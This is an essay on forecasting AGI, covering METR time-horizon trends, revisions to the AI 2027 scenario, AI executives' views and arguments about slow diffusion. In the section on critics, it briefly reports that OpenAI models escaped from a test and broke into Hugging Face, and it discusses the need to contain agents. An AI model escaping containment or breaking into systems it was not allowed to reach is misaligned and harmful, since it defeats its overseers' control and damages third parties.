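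The doubling time has also changed over the years and with the choice of tasks. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025 (ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

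A straight line also assumes that every tenfold increase in task length is equally hard. The statistician William Fithian checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He reports that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from AI systems crossing this range, where difficulty barely rises with length. Above half an hour, the relationship between length and difficulty looks regular, but a forecast about year-long tasks extends it far beyond any task METR has timed.

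Benchmark scores may also overstate how much real work AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He calculates that the benchmark estimates at 80% reliability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If that gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half at METR's latest rate, which is too short a delay to put AGI decades away. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which means that the time horizon for real work takes longer to double, so the delay gets longer the further ahead one looks.

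None of this gives a date for AGI, because nobody knows what time horizon AGI would have. AGI may not correspond to any time horizon if AI keeps improving at tasks with checkable answers while lagging at judgement. METR asked AI models to design tests and to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people.

Some forecasters extend trends in computing power instead. In 2020 Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and projected when somebody could afford that much. The median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite later versions with updated trends that give dates around 2030. This approach does specify a target, but only by assuming that the brain is a good guide to how much computation AGI needs.

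### Writing a scenario

A scenario gives dates to a whole chain of events. The best known, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at leading AI companies early in 2027, then takes over AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

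In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says *AI 2027* was meant to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be. Its overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The writers then had to decide what each stage would make possible, how much it would speed up the next, and what companies and governments would do in the meantime. Lifland acknowledges that a vague story is more likely to be true, but thinks working through a specific one is useful even if it is unlikely.

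Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a story contains ten independent details and a reader finds each of them 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. So nobody should treat the ending of *AI 2027* as a confident prediction, and a planner who prepares for that ending alone will probably prepare for the wrong thing. Scenarios are useful for exposing missing steps, because writing down which government does what in which month is harder than writing "governments will respond" in a policy paper.

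A date in a title can also be mistaken for a forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a further scenario published in 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, recommends that countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. But it forecasts that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the predictions in their own scenario, which few forecasters do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario put superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after it was published. At 65% of the pace, getting there would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in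 computing power and staff to slow, which would push the date later unless AI sped up the research. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%.

Their forecasts changed too. They now give dates for particular milestones, beginning with the "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029 at the end of 2025 and mid-2028 three months later, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

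Part of that change came from new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Another part came from lowering the target. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but changed this to one-year tasks after seeing how good a new Claude model was. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August the group admitted that the target was a huge weakness of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They began to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up software engineers, and their dates got slightly earlier.

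The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

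All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

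Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending figures on how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. They also ran their old model with many different settings, kept only the runs that matched the speed-up METR had reported, and found a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several use data from the same company and the last relies on the few matching runs of a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of that failure but reached no strong conclusion.

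Outsiders cannot check the main evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff did see that material, so their estimate deserves far more weight than a rumour, but it is weak support for moving a forecast by a year or more.

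Kokotajlo and his colleagues have been unusually open about revising their forecasts when evidence arrives, which is good practice. Still, careful forecasters should seldom see events happen that they gave less than a 4% chance, and within a year the group's dates had moved both later and earlier by large amounts. A hospital that had tied its training places to Kokotajlo's median would have had to rewrite its ten-year plan repeatedly.

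### Who was too slow

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but several other forecasts seem to have been too slow. The AGI dates from surveys of researchers, Metaculus and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, because the dates are still in the future.

Forecasts about particular abilities can be checked sooner, and some have been much too slow. The blog post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, released in September 2026, at a time horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The same authors, using data up to April 2026, had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for METR's main time horizon did better. Its 80th percentile was about 40 hours, which is roughly what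 was measured in November.

Forecasts of a slowdown have done no better so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for November, a doubling time of 3.6 months, also works out to about tenfold a year.

Other AI advances have come sooner than forecasters expected, which is some evidence that AGI will too. Anyone who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress in programming has lost a reason for that view. But the time until AGI depends on both how fast AI is moving and how far it has to go, and forecasts of these other advances are mostly evidence about the speed. Benchmarks provide little evidence of the distance. Sarma and colleagues note that AI models often saturate the leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release,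 yet people still disagree about whether AGI is close, distant or already here.

The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because one surprise can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. For example, companies might spend more on computing than forecasters expected, or find a better training method. A year or two of a single boom may contain only a few such independent surprises, too few to tell whether the same forecasters would also underestimate progress if money ran short or an important method stopped working.

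In August Lifland and colleagues also tried revenue as a measure. Nobody can train a model to pass it as a test, and it measures deployment, since customers pay only for what they find useful. But revenue could greatly understate how much work AI does, because AI can do some tasks for a small fraction of a worker's wage. If AI companies took in $100 billion a year, that would be less than 0.2% of what the world's workers earn, which is well over $50 trillion. AI would then seem nowhere near doing most economically valuable work, even if it had taken over a large share of the world's work. A forecaster could therefore predict revenue exactly and still be badly wrong about how much work AI was doing.

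## Which AI leaders prefer to prepare for better tools, and why

Some people who sell AI would rather do without a date for AGI, which is unsurprising because forecasters have moved their dates by years within a few months. The clearest example is Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French company that trains AI models and uses them to build custom tools for large firms. On the Big Technology Podcast in January 2026, he argued that a large firm has too many interlocking parts for "a single abstraction like AGI" to sort out, as quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*. He regards AGI mostly as a "north star", a direction in which to keep improving.

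Mensch has a point about firms. A car maker may keep its supplier records in six formats and run a factory on software that only two engineers understand. Buying a more capable model does not fix this. Somebody has to connect the model to the records, decide what it may change and teach the staff to check its work. But this is intellectual work, so an AI that matched people at all intellectual work could do it too. Like a good team of engineers, such an AI would not be a single answer for every firm, but it might solve the problems Mensch has in mind.

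Mensch used to put his view more strongly. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, reports that he told the New York Times in 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. The comparison to God fits superintelligence better, because AGI only has to match human intelligence, which already exists.

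Mensch still expects considerable change. In the same 2024 interview, he thought workers would have to retrain within about two years, not ten. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), a CNBC interview from June, he guessed that firms might spend about 10% as much on AI as they do on wages, or some $5 trillion worldwide, perhaps within five years. An industry with $100 billion in annual revenue would have to grow fifty-fold to reach that amount, more than doubling every year for five years.

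### Nvidia, Microsoft and the autonomy slider

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, took several positions on AGI in 2026. In March he declared that it had arrived, pointing to the popularity of an AI agent called OpenClaw. In July he said people should treat agents as tools, according to *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings* (Liang, 2026). TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* quotes him as saying on an earnings call in late August that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". He also dismissed the milestone as senseless on that call. Eleven days later, after OpenAI released Astra, he again declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors OpenAI had used to train Astra.

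These statements are compatible if AGI means software that does many useful tasks. But that definition makes the word "general" meaningless, because a pocket calculator also beats people at some tasks. Huang's statements over the year would not have helped a hospital manager decide how many radiologists to train.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at first sceptical of the term AGI. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. His language has since changed. In September he said that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026). By early November he was defending the word "superintelligence", as *Microsoft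 CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports. Two weeks later he called himself "AGI-pilled", at least about startling changes that AI might bring to the economy and politics, according to a report from The Verge in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026).

Then in December Nadella published an essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", on how firms should choose AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, reports that it advises them to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth", because AI is already capable enough for much office work. Nadella can hold both views, because a firm may not need the cleverest model to summarise its meetings even if cleverer models are about to change the economy around it. The essay is advice about buying software, not about what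 to expect from the next ten years.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, wants to build superintelligence and keep it tool-like. In a November 2025 essay, he proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would be far better than people in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, without being unbounded or highly autonomous. He also expects rapid change, telling the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months.

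Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, has given practical advice on the gradual approach. In a June 2025 talk to startup founders, he recommended products with an "autonomy slider" that lets users set how much the AI does. In a code editor, for example, that could range from finishing a line to working through the entire project. Karpathy was wary of impressive demonstrations. After a faultless half-hour ride in a self-driving car in 2013, he thought the technology was nearly ready, but companies were still working on it twelve years later. So he expected a decade of agents rather than a "year of agents", and in October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away.

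He moved his own slider faster than that suggests. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand in November and had left about 80% of it to agents in December. A slider lets users choose how much to delegate, but it doesn't control how fast the tools improve.

### Rejecting the word and expecting the event

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, criticizes the vocabulary more harshly than Mensch does. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called AGI and superintelligence "totally meaningless" terms that sounded like marketing. He then said he was among the most bullish people in the field about how fast AI would improve.

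Amodei believes in "the exponential", meaning that more computing power and data produce a better model every few months. He thinks people misjudge this kind of growth. Something that doubles every six months doubles four times in two years, so two years before it reaches full size, it is only a sixteenth as big and looks as if it has barely started.

Amodei calls what he expects "a country of geniuses in a data center". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% sure it would arrive within ten years. His doubts were mainly about disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and about work that is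 hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Amodei rejects the term "AGI", but preparing for the "country of geniuses" he describes means preparing for AGI, and arguably for superintelligence. Huang accepts the term but doesn't tie it to any particular event. Sorting AI leaders by whether they like the term would therefore group Amodei with Mensch, which wouldn't help a planner.

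Amodei also offers something more useful than a definition. In 2025 he had predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and some other companies, but that many people had thought he was predicting the end of 90% of programming jobs. He told Patel that these are "worlds apart" and listed the stages between them:

- AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them.
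- AI does 90% of what software engineers do today, including setting up systems, testing and writing memos, then all of it.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

A university deciding how many programmers to train couldn't learn from a forecast of the last stage whether the first will arrive ten months or ten years before it, or whether engineers will take on new work in between. Amodei expects all the stages to pass quickly, but not instantly, because firms need time to get legal approval, change security permissions and rewrite old software.

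### Leaders who want people to prepare for AGI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed a Google event in 2026 by saying that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Days later at Stanford, the university's president asked him what he meant (McDowell, 2026). Hassabis said he meant the new era that AGI would bring, and that he expected AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year. His singularity is milder than Vinge's, because he doesn't claim that it makes the future unpredictable. He compares the change to ten Industrial Revolutions at ten times the speed, taking a decade instead of a century.

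He used the word on purpose, "because I think society needs to hear that". He wants economists to work out now how everyone would benefit if AI made goods abundant, and he wants regulation that can change quickly, because a rule written two years ago would already be out of date. He is astounded that economists reply by asking where AI is in the GDP figures. But their question is fair, because a change on the scale he describes would have to appear in those figures eventually, and planners would like to know when.

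Hassabis also complained that some of his peers are "way too certain" in their pronouncements. He was mostly talking about consequences, which he insisted depend on what people do in the next few years. But plus or minus a year is a narrow range for a technology that may need discoveries nobody has made. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he had given AGI a 50% chance within the decade and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and improve its long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

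Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has gone further than Hassabis. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", a view close to Mensch's. On a podcast in July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Altman also describes the singularity as gradual. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* argued that the takeoff had already begun but would come bit by bit, and that people would soon treat each new wonder as routine.

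Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, dispute Altman's claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They argue that a singularity needs AI that improves itself, whereas today's models cannot change once training ends, and a better model requires another training run, which people start. They also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other.

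Models are fixed and do not edit themselves, but Good's argument requires only a machine that helps design the next one. METR's estimate that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence that this has begun. People still start the training runs, but that does not limit how quickly one run can follow another. The lack of a single ladder of intelligence is a better objection to the word "superintelligence" than to planning, because a hospital can count how many of its tasks AI does well without ranking AI and radiologists by intelligence. Still, Altman's announcement helps that hospital plan no more than Huang's did.

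Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, admits more openly that he cannot see far ahead. "Exponentials are very hard to think in," he says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from May 2026, and "anyone saying they know is guessing". When he extends the trend far enough, he sees a possible future in which jobs, companies or software no longer make sense. His evidence for the trend is his own experience. Eighteen months earlier, Claude Code could run for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong, and now he leaves hundreds of agents running overnight for 5 to 20 hours.

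Yet his advice for the next few years is the kind a trend planner would give. He tells new graduates to start companies, and tells firms to give every employee access to AI and see who finds a use for it. He predicts that a hundred times as many people will make software, though perhaps nobody will call them engineers. He compares AI to the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s but did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s, because early tractors were expensive, took training to use and worked only for some crops. Cherny sees the same problems with AI "on a speed run". If he is right about the exponential, companies could stop making sense soon after these graduates start them. He doesn't resolve this, but says there is a lot to do in the meantime.

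### How good the reasons are

The most common argument for leaving AGI out of a plan is that nobody can define it. The dispute over Astra supports this argument, but a planner can avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target. Old age has no agreed starting point either, so pension funds set a fixed age. Similarly, a hospital can ask when software will read chest scans, with no doctor checking each one, as reliably as its own radiologists do.

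Few of these leaders still say that AGI is a long way off, though that would be a better reason to prepare for tools instead. Mensch comes closest. In remarks published by École Polytechnique, he told students that nobody yet knows how to build AI that understands people, interacts with the real world or grasps the physics of materials. Karpathy's estimate that AGI was a decade away seemed pessimistic in 2025, but it takes about that long to train a radiologist. Anyone who leaves AGI out of a ten-year plan because it is distant has to be confident that it is well over ten years away.

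Customers do need help this year. Mensch told CNBC that they should get about two euros back for every euro they spend on AI, because otherwise "the entire thing is going to collapse". A manager choosing software for the next twelve months is right to ask, as Nadella does, what a task is worth, and a date for AGI would hardly change the answer. But many customers also make longer commitments. Airbus, a Mistral partner, builds aircraft that stay in service for decades. It can use better engineering software now, but it also has to decide whether an airliner that will fly in 2050 should have seats for two pilots.

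Karpathy and Altman are probably right that everything won't change on a single day. When Brockman said in September that AGI was here, hospitals still opened as usual the next morning. People who wait for a dramatic moment may therefore miss a change that is well under way. But steady growth can still add up to an enormous change, and much of it can come late. If something doubles every six months, as in Amodei's example, half of all its growth comes in the last six months.

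Some critics object that dramatic forecasts distract people from harms AI is already doing. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine-learning pioneer Jordan calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He does not mind people discussing it, but thinks it "very, very harmful" as the main way a society talks about AI. Riemer and Peter cite OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They think talk of agents "going rogue" blames the technology for a failure of OpenAI's security. Mensch agrees, and said in September that the American safety debate had been a cover for his competitors' negligence (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

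A minister who spends a week on human extinction does not spend it on fraud or faulty software, but none of these critics measures how much attention the forecasts have taken from other problems. The break-in shows that present and future dangers can need the same remedy. Better containment would have stopped these agents, and it would matter even more with stronger ones. Mensch himself says companies need systems to contain their agents, which can "do things that you do not expect". The complaint about distraction is most convincing against forecasts that come with no recommended action, such as the claim that we are in the singularity.

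### Who gains from which forecast

Companies that sell AI tools benefit when customers expect gradual progress. A firm that expects superintelligence in three years might put off a large software project because whatever it installs now would soon be obsolete. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, finds Nadella's essay persuasive but also convenient for the company that sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Companies that train the most advanced models need vast sums up front, so they benefit when investors expect enormous advances. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the public may be detecting "ulterior motives", such as raising money, behind some of the industry's messages.

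Most of these companies have both interests. Mensch wants customers to think about practical tools, but he is also raising capital for "bigger and more powerful models" and plans to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Huang estimated in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly, so Nvidia would sell many chips even if agents remained tools. The company reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year.

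The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think AGI talk mainly serves the people who make AI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term a vague signifier that helps executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money. They point out that definitions of AGI tend to suit whoever writes them. In a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. At the January 2025 launch of Stargate, a data centre project, the investor Masayoshi Son promised AGI "very, very soon", followed by superintelligence and a golden age. Hanna and Bender add that such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

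This is a good explanation of why politicians and investors hear so much about AGI, and the profit test illustrates it well, because a company can make $100 billion without inventing anything intelligent. It is much weaker as an argument that AGI won't happen. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as programs proficient only at predicting words from other words. That description was already a poor guide to what chatbots could do, and it is a worse one now that they finish a week's skilled work. AGI forecasts do not always serve deregulation either. Amodei used his to urge laboratories to slow down in September 2026, and David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". If critics can find selfish motives both for speeding up and for slowing down, such motives are weak evidence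 that the forecasts are wrong.

What a motive does is make a statement weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI has arrived, and then Huang announces that it has. Suppose too that Huang would be 90% likely to announce this if it were true and 80% likely if it were false, because it helps to sell chips. The listener's estimate should become

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

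The announcement is almost no evidence for the claim, but it is no reason for the listener to lower their estimate below 30%. If the same claim came from someone who would lose money by making it, and who was 30% likely to make it if it were true and 5% likely if it were false, the estimate should rise to 72%.

Sometimes the belief also came before the financial interest. Hassabis's fortune now depends on people believing in AGI, but he already believed in it when doing so was a handicap. In 2010 he pitched DeepMind to investors with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He recalls that they were confused, and says he would have worked on AI in a university if the company had failed.

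A few of these leaders have said things that did not obviously help them. In 2025, when his company had already raised close to $20 billion from investors, Amodei estimated a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years. Hassabis said he would rather have built AGI slowly, in a research centre like the physics laboratory CERN, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. These remarks deserve more weight than Huang's announcements, but not full weight, because an AI company can also profit from a reputation for candour.

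## Whether AI will keep improving gradually

Altman and Karpathy expect AI to change things gradually, but neither explains in much detail what would slow it down. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest explanation. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control throughout.

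### Speed limits on invention, products and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion is the spread of those products into everyday use in firms and institutions. For example, a model that can read a chest scan is an invention. To become a product, it also has to work with a hospital's image archive and satisfy a regulator. Diffusion takes longer still, because the hospital has to change its rotas, contracts and rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

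Each stage has its own speed limit.

- Invention needs new ideas, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ones. They neglected neural networks, the basis of all today's leading models, for decades. They also had to wait for suitable chips.
- Product development needs trial and error, which is slow when errors are expensive. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving supplies better data. But that loop took over two decades, because nobody could let the cars learn by crashing.
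- Diffusion needs people to reorganise their work. The long-delayed gains from electric power came only after factory owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Faster invention does little to shorten the other two stages, so the argument does not require AI progress to slow down. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent with their argument, but it means that most news about AI models does not test their theory.

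Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for deliberate harm. They pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can misuse a new capability without first getting an organisation to adopt it. Slow diffusion might therefore give a hospital years to adjust its staffing, but it would not protect the hospital's computers from someone with a new hacking tool.

### Hotz's argument from manufacturing

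The programmer George Hotz reaches a similar conclusion from his experience of making hardware. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he says he believed in a sudden takeoff driven by self-improving AI until he started shipping hardware. His company, comma, makes a product about as complicated as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, parts fail after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven. Goods from China come either by air, which is expensive, or by boat, which takes three weeks. A chip factory needs three months to make a chip, and he argues that replacing the people there with something cleverer would hardly help, because they are barely involved.

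Hotz is right that some processes take a fixed time, but several of the delays he cites come from mistakes, which better engineers make less often. A delay affects when the first chip arrives more than how many follow, since a factory works on many chips at once. AI can also improve without new chips, because existing machines can run better algorithms as soon as they are ready. Such algorithms account for much of the yearly growth in effective computing power.

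Manufacturing delays matter most for things like robots, power stations and data centres, and less for work people do at a screen, such as reading scans. Hotz does not think the delays will last forever. He expects machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, to succeed humanity in the long run.

### How fast AI is spreading

If diffusion is the main brake, the speed of adoption matters a great deal, and people disagree about how fast it is now. Within two years of the first mass-market products, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each.

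The newsletter AI as Normal Technology makes a good case that access to AI is a poor measure of its use. It reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but much of that use was for tasks like typing up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months, but the next 100 million apparently took about a year.

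Those figures are from 2025 or earlier, and spending has grown quickly since. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups, because customers have less reason to pay for something they don't use. But growth this fast cannot last long in a normal economy. If an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue grew eightfold every year, its revenue would reach about $50 trillion a year after three years, roughly what all the world's workers earn annually.

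In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of those jobs. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the computer did by nearly every measure, so he puts the median gap at 10 years, with a 25% chance that it is under three.

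Alexander's main reason for expecting a shorter gap is that AGI could help with its own adoption. A firm that bought computers in 1985 also had to find people to install and secure them and to train the staff, whereas AGI could do this itself. His main reason for expecting a longer gap is regulation, although he notes that it has delayed even the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

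He also expects AI to go from doing most knowledge work to outperforming the top human geniuses in most fields in about four years. In most of the futures he imagines, then, superhuman AI exists before ordinary firms have finished adopting human-level AI. This is the biggest problem for a planner who relies on slow diffusion. Electricity also kept improving while factories adopted it, but superhuman AI, unlike electricity, might be able to redesign the firms that adopt it.

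Alexander admits his numbers are guesses, but they are useful for a hospital. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. A student who starts medical school now would qualify as a radiologist between those dates. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that diffusion takes decades, the student would probably have years of ordinary work first, but might still see the job transformed before retiring.

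### Continuous growth can be fast

"Gradual" can mean that change comes without jumps, or that it comes slowly. People often cite evidence that change comes without jumps as if it showed that change is slow.

Suppose the capability of AI doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for time horizons. It then grows by about 19% a month, so no single month looks like a revolution. But it doubles three times in a year and fifteen times in five years:

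2³ = 8 and 2¹⁵ = 32,768

AI capability can grow continuously at either a fast or a slow rate, but only slower growth gives institutions much time to adapt. If capability doubled every four months, a hospital that reviews its plans once a year would face tools eight times as capable as those at its previous review. If capability doubled every two years, it would grow less than sixfold in five years.

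A smooth trend may not continue. Multiplying a 40-hour time horizon by 32,768 gives about 650 years of full-time work. It is hard to say what a task of that length would be, so either the trend will slow or the measure will stop being very informative.

Falling costs can also bring large changes without a jump in AI capability. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI job at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small clinic could then afford what only a government can afford now, even if the best AI had not improved at all. Genewein and colleagues expect a series of large changes in many fields, rather than a single one when AGI arrives.

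### How small gains make a tool suddenly useful

Steady improvement can also make a tool useful abruptly. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is then 0.95^n.

| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 30-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
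| 98% | 90% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.65% | 98% | 90% | 70% |

If an agent's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.65%, its success rate on 30-step tasks rises from 21% to 90%. Anyone who uses the agent only for five-step tasks would see a modest improvement. If the error rate halved every four months, the per-step rate would take about 15 months to rise this much.

The agent's usefulness changes even more sharply. Suppose a 30-step task takes a clerk an hour, checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the clerk has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 21% success rate, the average time is 15 minutes of checking plus 79% of an hour, or about 62 minutes, so the clerk is better off without the agent. At 90%, 15 months later, the average falls to 21 minutes, and an office manager who sensibly rejected the agent after testing it at the start would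 be relying on an outdated result.

The same arithmetic explains why some tasks take so long to automate. If a task allows only one error in a million steps, an agent that starts with a 5% error rate has to halve it almost 16 times. That takes just over five years at four months per halving, and nearly 16 years at a year per halving. A self-driving car could therefore give Karpathy a faultless ride in 2013 even though the technology still needed more than a decade of work.

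Real agents do not fit the model exactly. Some notice their own mistakes and go back, which helps. Some tasks have one step much harder than the rest, so improvement on the others makes little difference. Still, anyone preparing for slightly more autonomous tools should expect some of them to go from useless to valuable between annual reviews.

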